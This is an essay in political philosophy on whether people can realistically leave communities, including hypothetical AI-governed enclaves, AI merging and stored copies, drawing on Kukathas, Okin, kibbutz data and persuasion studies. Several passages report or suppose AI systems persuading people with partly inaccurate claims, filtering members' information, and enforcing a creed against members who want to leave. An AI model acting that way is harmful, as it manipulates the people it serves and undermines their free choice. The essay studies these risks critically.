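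In short-lived projects, leaving solves most disputes. Buterin notes that unhappy participants can start their own version, as happened when Vitalia, a spinoff devoted to longevity, split in two. Permanent places face more obstacles. Most countries will not give up sovereignty, so zones remain under a host state, which could suddenly withdraw its permission. People who leave also need another country to admit them, and Buterin's maps show that a Singaporean can visit more places without a visa than an Indian can. He suggests collective visas, under which a government approves a tribe and then automatically admits the 100 to 1,000 people on its list. These visas would let many people in, but might make it harder to leave the tribe if members who quit also lost the right to stay in the country.

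Buterin's main argument for tribes and zones is that they are the safest way to test a radical idea. The idea's supporters have to build something small and persuade people to come, and everyone else can see how it turns out. He expects the world to offer somewhat more choice, but doesn't expect most people to live in tribes or zones. Like Nozick's case for experiments, the argument is much weaker if participants cannot go home afterwards.

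### Different AI systems for different communities

Communities could also live side by side and use AI systems with different values. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively help people to flourish, but that no single developer should decide what flourishing means. If one institution builds its values into a model before anyone can adapt it, every community that uses the model inherits those values. The paper favours a variety of base models that intermediary organisations and communities adapt, with many legitimate centres of oversight. It draws partly on work by Leibo and colleagues (2025), among others, on designing for disagreement instead of expecting people's values to converge. It contrasts this approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values.

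In an early experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with the AI company Anthropic to recruit about 1,000 people to draft principles for a model, then trained the model on them. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on benchmarks. A community with a fixed creed could train a model on its own doctrine in a similar way.

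This arrangement needs no new land and very little physical separation. A person who dislikes one system can in principle switch to another without leaving their family or job. But the proposal would let both individuals and communities decide what their AI aims at, and it gives little detail on what happens when a member and the community disagree. If the community controls the system that teaches its members and answers their questions, a member may get a poor account of the alternatives. The proposal also calls for systems that people can keep revising, which the fixed-creed community would refuse.

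### What happens to people born inside

The designs differ most in how they treat people who never chose. The table shows how each design treats them, or the most likely reading where an author does not say.

| Design | Who may join | Who may leave | What crosses the border | Who enforces it | People born inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-free galaxy | Everyone alive at the start | Apparently nobody | Nothing enters | An AI system limited to the ban | No exit and no view out |
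| Stratified utopia | People whose wishes suit the level | People who know of other levels | No news from outer levels | Unsettled; perhaps AI-backed contracts | Can move at death if they would approve |
| Personal universes | Everyone, in a world each | Anyone sharing a world; otherwise unclear | Visitors | A superintelligence | No rule |
| Meta-utopia | Anyone | Anyone | People and ideas, with some defences | A democratic world federation | Same right to leave as others |
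| Tribes and zones | Those whom the tribe or host admits | Anyone whom another country admits | People, goods and ideas | The host state | No special rule |
| Many AI systems | Anyone who adopts a system | Anyone free to switch | Nearly everything | Many overseers | No rule |

Of the proposed arrangements, the AGI-free galaxy has the most careful process for joining but the worst provision for leaving. The first generation gives its consent, but their descendants live under the ban without being asked. A temporary ban would help some of them. If people live for 80 years, anyone born after the twentieth year of a 100-year ban will live to see it end, but everyone born in the first 920 years of a 1,000-year ban will die before it does. Even then, the end of the ban would only let people build their own AI, and the rest of humanity may be out of reach by that time.

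Two of the designs offer a way out at death. In *Stratified Utopia*, people who die in the inner levels move to an outer one if they would endorse this on reflection, and someone who believes that death should be final stays dead. kh mentions a similar option, in which the AI revives people somewhere that has no contact with the galaxy. These rules limit how much anyone loses, but people still spend their whole lives without knowing they had a choice. It is also hard to determine what a person would endorse. A newborn has no attachments, so its idealised wishes would probably favour the richer life outside, but most adults raised in the community might well prefer to stay. *Stratified Utopia* does not specify whose reflection should count.

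Ramsahoye gives later members the same formal right to leave as everyone else, but he recognises that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could produce members who never want to leave. His standards, like Nozick's framework, would need a further rule against this.

The AGI-free galaxy could adopt a simpler remedy, since it already has a capable AI system. That system could tell each inhabitant at adulthood that other ways of life exist, and transport anyone who asks to leave. The galaxy would then have to stay close enough for the journey, and its people would grow up knowing that a superintelligence would offer to take them elsewhere. kh wants to spare them that kind of influence, so the founders would have to accept a less complete escape from AI so that their children could leave.

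## Does a right to leave protect adult members?

Adults who join a community by choice seem to need less protection than people born into it, because they can leave. The archipelago model relies heavily on this. Even a rule that nobody can ever change may be tolerable to someone who can leave. Political theorists disagree about what the right to leave must include to protect adult members.

### Kukathas's case for a bare right

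Kukathas wants nobody to have to live against their conscience, so he would let people leave any community they reject. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) explain in *Living According to Conscience* that his only other limits on a community's authority over its members are bans on slavery and physical coercion.

Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, who lives in a village where her role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this role and doesn't want to live anywhere else, and nobody forbids her to leave. Kukathas counts her as free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because she has not rejected the life she has. He admits that practices as bad as female genital mutilation could continue under his scheme. This troubles him, but he is more wary of giving a state the authority to settle what is morally right.

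Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of a second woman, Meliha, who is in a position like Fatima's but hates it. She finds her community's values morally outrageous and stays only because she does not know that other communities exist. Nobody is coercing her, yet she lives against her conscience every day, which is what Kukathas wanted to prevent. Even if she learned about the alternatives, the journey might kill her, and her closed upbringing has left her without the skills to live decently anywhere else. In either case, she has a formal right to leave but no realistic way to do so. The example is effective because it relies on Kukathas's own standard of conscience and does not assume that autonomy is valuable.

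Kukathas replies that an employer who raises a worker's wage makes it more expensive for the worker to quit, and nobody thinks the employer has done anything wrong. Baccarini and Perhat respond that Meliha faces more than the ordinary difficulty of leaving, since all her prospects outside are miserable and her community's own practices made them so. A pay rise makes staying better without changing the worker's prospects elsewhere, whereas keeping someone ignorant makes leaving worse. A fairly usable rule would be for a guarantor to let communities make staying as attractive as they like, but stop them from trapping members by making their prospects outside worse.

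### Is leaving a group easier than leaving a country?

Churches, ethnic groups and universities regulate belief and behaviour in ways that would be obviously unjust if a state did the same. Leslie Green's *Rights of Exit* (1998) starts with the usual reply to members who complain, that they should love it or leave it. Few people would accept that reply from a government that persecuted its citizens but kept the border open. Exit can be enough protection within a group only if leaving a group is far less risky than leaving a country, which Green takes to be the real issue. Green agrees with Kukathas that people may freely take on large risks, but thinks this does not show that members need no rights besides exit.

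A tennis club easily passes Green's test, but a group that contains someone's family, job and language may not. The communities in the archipelago model are even less likely to pass, because many would resemble small countries, with their own territory, economy and laws. By Green's reasoning, their members should have some of the protections that citizens have against a state, in addition to the right to leave.

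The members with the most reason to leave a group tend to have the fewest means to do so. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, argues that women are often the least able to use a right to leave. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up expecting to defer to men. Okin still holds that the individual's right to leave must override any right of the group (quoted in Ben-Porath 2010, *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*), but she thinks it has to be a right that women can realistically exercise. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, adds that a woman who leaves may lose her property, custody of her children and contact with her family and friends, and that in some places no wider society is open to her.

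Kukathas replies to Okin in *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012). According to the summary in Martínez Vera's *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (2013), he defends a "principle of simple exit", under which no group has the authority to make anyone stay, but no one is promised the means to leave. Among other measures, Okin wants the state to punish people who force women to marry. Kukathas would use the state only as a last resort, because its intervention may make matters worse. He thinks that reform should come from inside the group, and that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave. He accepts that people who leave need somewhere to go. He also accepts that his principle will not satisfy everyone, but says the same of every alternative.

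The point about incentives seems weak. A woman without schooling or money may want very badly to leave, but that lack also stops her. Kukathas's point about the state is stronger. Zucker, who is no ally of his, observes that minority women rarely gain when the authorities imprison their relatives, and often end up poorer and more distressed. But this counts only against clumsy help, and a guarantor could offer other kinds.

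Zucker proposes treating exit as a matter of degree. Someone might leave a marriage or withdraw from one practice and remain in the community. States could begin by removing the discriminatory barriers that keep minority women from welfare and legal aid. In the fixed-creed community, a member might keep her home and friends but refuse to let the AI judge rule on her marriage. The founders could object that a creed with optional parts is no longer the creed they locked in. Complete departures leave the creed intact for everyone who stays, but a guarantor would have to decide how much partial exit a community must accept.

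### Which costs may a group impose?

The political philosopher Brian Barry was much more critical of illiberal groups than Kukathas, but he also thought that they could run themselves as they liked if membership was voluntary. His condition is that people who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses" (*Culture and Equality*, 2001; the chapter also appears in Matravers and Pike's anthology *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, 2003). He compares the bare right of exit with the Peace of Augsburg, the 1555 settlement that let German princes choose the religion of their lands. Subjects who rejected the prince's religion could emigrate, but only after paying off their debts to him, which some could not afford.

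Barry divides the burdens of leaving according to what a state can and should do about them. Some are beyond any state's power to remedy, such as an excommunicated Catholic's loss of the sacraments. Others come from people using their ordinary liberties, as when former friends refuse to eat with a leaver or speak to them. Barry thinks members may do this, since the state could stop it only by forcing people to be friends. But a state should prevent violence against leavers and stop employers from firing workers for leaving a church.

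Shunning is the hardest of these to judge. Each person has a right to end a friendship, but if everyone a leaver knows does so on the same day, the prospect may keep people from leaving about as well as a locked gate. AI could make this worse. If the fixed-creed community's systems automatically blocked all messages from former members, a mother who wanted to hear from her son could not, and his isolation would no longer result from her choice. A guarantor that accepted Barry's division could keep a communication channel open for any relative who wants to use it, without requiring anyone to answer.

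Judges have also disagreed about whether former members can claim a share of a group's property. The Hutterites are a Christian sect whose members live in farming colonies and own nothing individually. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men whom a Manitoba colony had expelled for adopting another faith sued for a share of the assets they had spent years helping to build. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The majority saw the colony as an arm of the church, not a partnership, so the men had no share to withdraw. One judge, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion and that the colony's rules made this nearly impossible.

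Canadian courts have since done more to protect members from unfair expulsion procedures than to ensure they have the means to live afterwards. In a 1992 case, Lakeside Colony asked the courts to remove several members it had expelled without giving them a chance to respond. Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters*, a legal summary, reports the court's view that judges should stay out of doctrine but may step in when civil or property rights are at stake. The court did not enforce the expulsion because the members had not received proper notice. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* quotes a later ruling that people who validly lose their membership also lose the right to live in the colony. A Hutterite who leaves in the proper way may therefore still have to start again with almost nothing.

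### Who left the kibbutzim

The kibbutzim, Israeli communities that shared their income equally and owned property in common, were comparatively easy to leave. Nobody held members by force, and those who left could stay in the same country and speak the same language.

*Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky 2004) linked individual records from the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses to compare people who moved from a kibbutz to a city with those who stayed. The leavers tended to be more skilled than the stayers. Abramitzky's later *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* found that they also had more education. Judging by their wages after they left, leavers with little education also seem to have had abilities that their schooling did not reveal. People who joined kibbutzim, by contrast, had been earning less than those who did not join.

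Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon (2014) used data on all kibbutz members to study young couples. Couples with higher incomes or fewer children were the most likely to leave. Before 1996, members shared the cost of raising children equally. When parents had to pay more of it themselves, lifetime fertility fell by an estimated 0.59 children among the couples affected. The way a community shares costs can thus influence how many children people have, which can influence whether they leave.

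Common property also kept people in. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) compares kibbutzim that a financial crisis in the late 1980s hit to different degrees. The most productive members were the most likely to leave, but greater communal wealth reduced departures. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that people who leave can take their brains with them but not their houses, and he calls communal wealth a "lock-in device", meaning that it gives members a reason to stay.

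In a hypothetical community of 100 members, half produce 140 a year each and half produce 60. They share this income equally, so everyone receives 100. The use of houses and other common property is worth another 50 a year to each member who stays. A productive member gets 150 by staying and would get 140 by leaving without a share of the property, so the productive members stay. If a crisis halves the value of the property, staying is worth only 125 and they leave. The income of each remaining member then falls from 100 to 60.

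Now suppose the crisis never happens but leavers can take their share of the property with them. Leaving is worth 190, and the community loses its productive half even in good times. The best argument for the ruling in *Hofer* is that a right to withdraw a full share could make communal ownership impossible for people who sincerely want it. Communal ownership also fits awkwardly with the rule about pay rises. The common houses make staying better, but they also make leaving worse, because a member who spent twenty years building them has fewer savings than if they had worked elsewhere.

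The example also shows why a guarantor should not infer much from a low rate of departure. The productive members who stay for 150 might be devoted to equality, or they might want to keep their houses. Members of other groups face different obstacles to leaving. Ultra-Orthodox Jews can own property and save money, so unlike Hutterites they can prepare financially to leave, but savings do not help with a hostile family or an unfamiliar job market. Alexander's observation that few Americans change states for political reasons also suggests that staying is weak evidence of approval.

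### Do departures improve the group?

A right to leave might also help the people who never use it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can exit, as customers do when they change brands, or use voice, which means complaining, arguing and organising for change. Departures can push leaders to reform. But the first people to leave are often those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most dissatisfied customers could switch to trucks.

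Both effects are plausible for kibbutzim. A community that fears losing its most productive members has a reason to pay them more, and many kibbutzim did eventually give up equal pay. This change favored the members with the best prospects elsewhere. Meliha has no such leverage because her threat to leave would not be credible.

Exit can also weaken opposition within a group enough to make a rule permanent. Suppose the low-technology community has 100 members and can lift its ban by majority vote, and five members turn against the ban every year. If they all stay, they have 55 votes after eleven years and can lift it. If each leaves on turning against the ban, opponents never hold more than five votes, and after eleven years the community consists of 45 supporters who could still lift it but have no wish to. That may be a good outcome for both the supporters who stay and the opponents who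 leave, since each group lives under rules it accepts. It is worse for someone who opposes the ban but cannot bear to leave, and who loses allies every year. Kukathas wants reform to come from inside, but easy exit can remove the people who would bring it about.

The fixed-creed community would gain even less from Hirschman's first effect, because neither complaints nor departures can change its creed. Its leaders may not mind losing members either, if AI systems do most of the labor. Exit could still rescue individuals, but it would no longer pressure the group to treat those who stay well.

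### Somewhere to arrive

Ben-Porath shifts attention from the group people leave to the society they enter. She thinks that a minimal right of exit is little more than a formality, while stronger versions, which require groups to change their schooling or property rules, may destroy ways of life that other members value. She would keep the right narrow, enforce the ordinary law against abuse, and add what she calls entrance paths, which are practical help with joining the wider society.

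Ben-Porath's main case is the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Polygamy there required fewer young men than young women, so the leader, Warren Jeffs, sent some of the young men away. Others chose to leave. Many of these "lost boys" went through unemployment and substance abuse, and Ben-Porath suggests that their experience may have made other boys less inclined to go. A formal right to leave can therefore protect members less once they hear that the first people to use it fared badly.

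The help she proposes resembles what countries offer immigrants. Organisations of former members could receive tax exemptions and work with community colleges. Clinics could help with health care, housing and banking. Utah and 13 other states already let some runaway or homeless minors become legally independent, which makes it easier for an older teenager to get a job or medical treatment. Wisconsin could have set up a fund for adult education when the Amish won the right to take their children out of school early.

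To address the Hutterite problem, the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev had suggested that colonies set aside a small fund to give each leaver a few thousand dollars. Ben-Porath agrees about the money but thinks the public should pay, because the colony already loses a member, while the wider society gains one and is the one that values free movement. In the example with 100 members, an outside fund would leave the common property untouched, but it would not stop productive members from leaving. Staying was worth 150 and leaving 140, so a permanent payment of more than 10 a year would be enough to persuade them to leave. A grant that covers the first year or two would disturb the community less and still help someone with nothing.

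Entrance paths only help people who have decided to leave or at least know that they could, so they would do nothing for Meliha while she believes that no other communities exist. Ben-Porath wants to avoid interfering inside groups, but somebody has to tell Meliha about other communities. Bouke De Vries, in a thesis at the University of St Andrews, accepts more interference for this reason. He would let illiberal groups govern themselves only if their adults can realistically change their affiliation, which he would secure partly through compulsory education, money for some leavers and a majority culture that is open to them. A superintelligence might be able to interfere less, because it could speak privately to every adult about the alternatives and leave the group's other practices alone.

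### What a superintelligence could and could not remove

Most of the practical obstacles in these cases come from scarcity, and a capable guarantor could deal with them cheaply. Losses that involve other people or a person's own beliefs are much harder to address.

| Cost of leaving | What a superintelligence could do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Money and housing | Provide a home and an income on arrival | The loss of a particular home or piece of land |
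| Travel | Fetch anyone who asks | Little, unless the community is very far away |
| Skills and language | Teach, translate and explain | Some years of feeling foreign |
| Safety | Protect leavers from retaliation | Fear before the decision |
| Family and friends | Carry messages and arrange visits | Relatives who refuse contact |
| Faith | Find fellow believers elsewhere | The belief that leaving forfeits salvation |
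| Belonging | Introduce leavers to one another | The loss of a shared past |

Kukathas opens his reply to Okin with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman, who writes that she could break with the old traditions of her country but is held back by "the love I have for those who gave me life". No amount of money or protection would have helped much with that. A guarantor could perhaps persuade believers that leaving is not a sin, or make leavers miss their parents less, but that would mean changing people's minds to suit its own idea of freedom. It seems better to accept that leaving will remain hard in some of these ways. Jacob Levy, whom Ben-Porath cites, goes further and says that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture at all.

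Leaving may also become harder in some practical ways over time. Someone who leaves the low-technology community after five years returns to a world they remember, but after fifty years that world might be almost unrecognisable. Help that was enough for the first leavers would then be too little for later ones, so a guarantor would have to keep adjusting its support as the outside world changed.

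### A checklist for realistic exit

The kibbutz evidence suggests that the people who leave are often the ones who find leaving easiest. A guarantor should therefore apply the following conditions to the adult who would find leaving hardest, not to the average member.

1. They know that they may leave, and have heard about real alternatives from someone the group does not control.

2. They can discuss leaving in private, without relatives or leaders finding out.

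3. They need nobody's permission, and no debt or contract can hold them.

4. Someone will take them out safely and protect them from retaliation afterwards.

5. They will have enough to live on while they settle in, from a fund that does not depend on the group's goodwill.

6. Another society will admit them, teach them what they need to know, and put them in touch with people who left before them.

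7. They can stay in contact with any relative who wants it, and a parent who leaves gets a fair hearing about custody.

8. They can try life outside before deciding, for example by spending a year away with their place in the community kept open.

9. The offer comes round again at regular intervals, because someone who turns it down at 25 may want it at 50.

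## Can people still leave after a group has changed their minds or bodies?

Every condition of realistic exit assumes that a person can want to leave. An adult could join a community with full knowledge and free consent, then undergo a change that makes those conditions useless. The change may remove the wish to leave, as with MacAskill's believer, who alters their own mind so that no evidence can shake their faith. The group may filter what its members hear until they cannot imagine another life. Or a member may join their mind to others so thoroughly that no separate person remains to leave. A messenger from the guarantor could help someone who has never heard of the outside world, but someone who has lost the wish to leave would stay even after hearing the messenger.

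### Why people might choose a closed life

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that many people will close themselves off voluntarily. His scenario assumes that neither AI systems nor a small group of humans seizes power, that everyone shares in the new wealth, and that no government decides how far AI may help people protect their beliefs from change.

Even then, he expects the outside world to become more frightening. AI could produce media and test provocative ideas far faster than human writers can. Today only very rich people are worth a skilled manipulator's time, but cheap AI labour would make everyone worth targeting. A stranger who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI system spent the equivalent of years preparing. People who wanted shelter from the outside world would be right that it was dangerous.

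It would also become easier for groups to isolate their members. Churches already run youth groups and recommend content filters, but this takes constant work and members still encounter outside ideas. AI could write thousands of novels that fit a congregation's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers, and it could read every message a member receives. Members of closed communities usually miss out on good careers, which would matter less if nobody needed to work. If leaders no longer died, they would never have to hand over power to successors with different ideas.

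Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI system how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. It replies that they will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it, and otherwise lose it. The pastor asks how to do this, and some of the congregation follow the AI's advice. In the year 3000, a Christian homeschooling group still meets every Wednesday and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Nobody in the story has to lie to the adults or force them to do anything.

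Many people Shlegeris knows are more optimistic than he is. They expect that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, so creationists would eventually accept what geologists have found. He thinks they mistake their own psychology for everyone's. He predicts that most people would choose a belief at the core of their identity over a principle such as believing what they would believe if they were wiser, and that they would switch to another AI if a superintelligent one told them their faith was unfounded.

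A reply in the comments on Cosmos Institute's *Can old ideas survive the AI age* argues that a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which takes the capacity to reflect. This offers believers themselves a reason to stay open, but it is an argument about what they should value and doesn't show that they will act on it.

The optimists may be right about what people would want after long reflection, and Shlegeris may be right that few would begin it. He has no data, and his pastor is a hypothetical example. But communities can close more easily than they can reopen, so closed ones could accumulate even if only a few people chose them each year. His forecast also assumes there is no guarantor. If a guarantor told every adult about the alternatives, members of the congregation could still decline to listen, but they would do so knowingly.

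### How far conversation with AI moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how easily AI changes people's political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, while the model tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the factual claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

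A small community could produce this kind of persuasion. Extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

Joining a community is an action, however, and a change in someone's opinions may not reliably predict what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported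 the cause. A recruiter's AI may therefore have the most influence on people who already like a community but haven't joined it, and their consent would look the most wholehearted.

Neither study shows what happens inside a closed community, and neither measured whether anyone stopped wanting to leave a group. Participants were paid to speak for a few minutes about public causes, then returned to lives where they heard other views. A closed community could influence its members for years without competing views, which might produce much larger effects. But religious beliefs central to a person's life might be harder to change than a view on transport policy.

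### Wants that fit what is available

Members of a closed community may say they are content because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) calls wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences, and asks why satisfying them should count in favour of an arrangement. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are too green. He stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

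People also adjust their wants deliberately, and often sensibly, as when someone with a bad knee takes up swimming. Elster needs to separate this "character planning" from sour grapes. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) proposes that an adaptive preference depends on a covert influence, meaning an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. If the fox realized he was calling the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them, he could not go on doing so for that reason, whereas the swimmer can know that a bad knee led to the swimming and still want to swim.

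A guarantor can therefore test a missing wish to leave by explaining to the member how they lost it and seeing whether they remain content. This should detect the problem in many members of filtered communities, but not in MacAskill's believer, who knows exactly what they did to their mind and is glad of it. Asking whether members approve of having no wish to leave is not enough either. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her reluctance may be more her own than her wish to be rid of it. A member who asks the community to take away their doubts could be in the same position.

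### Binding a later self

The believer's defenders could say that adults may do as they like with their own minds, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets a limit to this kind of argument. Mill reasons that society should usually leave people's voluntary choices alone, partly because choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices in a single act, so his remaining a slave is not evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that freedom cannot include the freedom to give it up. Nozick would allow the sale, but a community that removes the wish to leave also destroys the evidence his framework relies on.

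Mill admits that his reasoning applies far beyond slavery and that ordinary life needs binding promises. He doubts that people should ever be completely barred from retracting an agreement, unless it concerns money. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should lapse after a limited time, but finds it too simple, because someone who has encouraged others to plan their lives around a promise owes them something, even if the law lets that person go.

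Another argument is that the person who wants to leave may not be the person who made the promise. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could plausibly feel bound to refuse, because the young man who received her promise no longer exists to release her from it. For Parfit, what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and this weakens over the decades.

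The AI judge of the fixed-creed community could claim the wife's role and refuse every later plea on behalf of the founders' younger selves. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, shows why this would not work. If the middle-aged man is a different person, then the young man gave away someone else's inheritance, and Parfit accepts that one person's promise cannot bind another. The wife has also aged twenty years, so she may not be the person who made the promise, and her husband may no longer exist.

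Parfit's view also gives the later self a claim to protection. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote on what happens to them, and holds that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. By this reasoning, a founder is partly a later member of the community after forty years, and their original consent covers them less with each decade.

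A defender of permanence can answer that a vow people can drop at will is a different and lesser thing. In *A Defence of Rash Vows* (1901), G. K. Chesterton says modern people would call a man mad for vowing to hop to the City of London on one leg every Thursday, though earlier ages honoured vows just as odd. He describes a vow as an appointment with oneself at a distant time, with the danger that one will not turn up. Medieval theologians compared making a vow to giving away a tree along with its fruit, because the person gives up the power to do otherwise as well as the act. Likewise, a spouse who promises to stay offers something that a spouse who stays only while the marriage is pleasant cannot.

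This seems right, and it is a good reason to let people make vows that are painful to break. It is a much weaker reason to allow the believer's alteration. Keeping an appointment is an achievement only for someone who could have missed it, and the altered believer no longer could. The believer may reply that they care about salvation, not achievement. That is consistent, but it defends the alteration as insurance and no longer relies on what people admire in vows.

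Catholic practice suggests a middle way. According to Catholic Treasury Network, people cannot release themselves from a vow, but a competent Church authority can dispense them from it if it conflicts with a greater good, or replace it with another obligation. A guarantor could make release similarly slow and serious, but without the power to refuse it. Members could leave on any day, but would be formally released from the vow only after asking several times over a year. Parfit notes that craving or extreme temptation can cloud judgement, as the Sirens' song did for Odysseus. Most such states would pass within a year, while a real change of ideals would remain.

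### What leaving means for a joined mind

People might merge with AI out of fear as well as ambition. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* cites a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put humans and machines on one team. A guarantor that kept the peace would give people less reason to merge out of fear, though some would still want a larger mind.

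Leaving is harder the more deeply a person has merged with an AI. Someone who uses an implant as a tool can switch it off and be slower without it. If the AI holds years of their memories and does most of their reasoning, switching it off could resemble a severe brain injury, even though the community could truthfully say that nobody was stopping them from leaving. A guarantor could require the community to let leavers take a copy of the AI parts with them. Copying software takes nothing from those who stay, whereas giving a leaver a share of a kibbutz's houses does. Memories that several members share are harder to divide, because the others may not want a leaver to keep memories of their private lives.

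In the deepest mergers, members share their memories and make every decision together, so no single member holds the right to leave. A wish to leave might appear only as an inner conflict, which the joined mind settles the way a person settles a passing doubt. Nobody calls this oppression in an individual, but it might be oppression in a joined mind if the dissenting part could live and speak for itself once separated. A guarantor could test whether it can by separating it temporarily.

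Parfit imagines dividing into two people and argues that, although he would be neither of them, his relation to each would contain what matters in survival. Perhaps a joined mind could divide in the same way without either side suffering anything like death. But a person who separates after thirty years may have more in common with the joined mind than with the person who entered it, in which case leaving would not give them back their old self.

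### Stored copies and copies left outside

A copy made before the merger seems to remedy this, because someone could still live without having merged. The community could store the copy unconscious, or the copy could go on living outside, as in kh's proposal that a person branch before moving to the galaxy without AI.

A member who has merged with a group cannot get out, even if a copy of them from before the merger was stored. Parfit imagines a scanner that makes a replica of him on Mars while he stays on Earth with only a few days to live. He thinks the replica's survival is about as good as his own, but many people would disagree if they were the one on Earth. *Persons in Prospect*, an essay on Parfit's case, distinguishes two questions that he tends to treat as one: which features of oneself one wants to see survive, and which future people one has grounds to care about in the first person.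 A stored copy does well on the first question because it keeps the member's character and memories exactly as they were, but it gives an unhappy member nothing to look forward to.

A copy living outside the community also becomes a different person over time, with its own friends and work, and has no duty to take anyone back. A stored copy stays the same but wakes to a changed world, perhaps decades after everyone it knew changed or died. A community that controls the storage can delete the copy or never wake it, so the guarantor would have to store the copy instead.

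Copies may be more useful as witnesses. The guarantor could wake one, show it the merged member's life, and ask whether it would still join. If the copy were horrified, that would be a reason to look more closely, but it should not decide the matter, because the copy would then be overruling a later self, as the young Russian tried to do. Waking a copy also creates someone with interests of their own, who may object to going back into storage.

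### Safeguards on consent

**Waiting periods** help if persuasion fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a ten-point shift would shrink to about four. The evidence on values is thinner and mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 adults, found only a temporary shift in people's priorities after they talked with a model. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that shifts in moral judgement had not faded after two weeks, but it tested only 53 people. Waiting several months would be safer than waiting a few weeks, and the candidate should spend that time away from the community, because a recruiter who keeps talking to them can renew the effect.

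Candidates who wait can also learn from earlier members. But altered members would report contentment whatever their lives were like, so their reports are weak evidence. People who tried the change and reversed it could tell candidates more, so a guarantor could insist that the first members use a reversible version for some years.

**Staged steps** let people turn back early, but they can also draw people in. In the petition experiments, asking for small commitments first raised signing by 20.6 points, about as much as the other methods. If a member merges with AI by handing over a tenth of their remaining unaided thinking each year, and consents afresh each time, then after seven years less than half of the thinking behind that consent is their own. Before agreeing to each new step, the member should undo the last one for a month or so and decide while it is still undone. Once a step can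 no longer be undone in this way, the guarantor should treat it as the irreversible one, however small it looks.

**Outside advice** can begin with a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some participants a general warning before an AI system tried to change their views, and found that the warning offered some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read that it was biased. The stronger version of the message showed Altman beside a politician from the opposing party. A community's preacher could discredit the guarantor's adviser in much the same way. The adviser would have to be accurate even if that made it less persuasive, and candidates should be able to choose a human adviser instead.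 Mill saw considerable force in the idea that a state may keep away persuaders who profit from a person's choice, though he left the question open. That idea would justify barring a community's own AI from the final interview.

**Periodic offers to reverse the change** suit members who have heard little about life outside the group, provided the group doesn't filter the offer. They don't help a believer who has removed their own capacity to accept. The guarantor could require believers to agree beforehand that it will suspend the alteration every ten years and ask again. But the altered believer would probably see the suspension as an attack on their faith and refuse it. The guarantor would then have to override either the earlier agreement or the present refusal.

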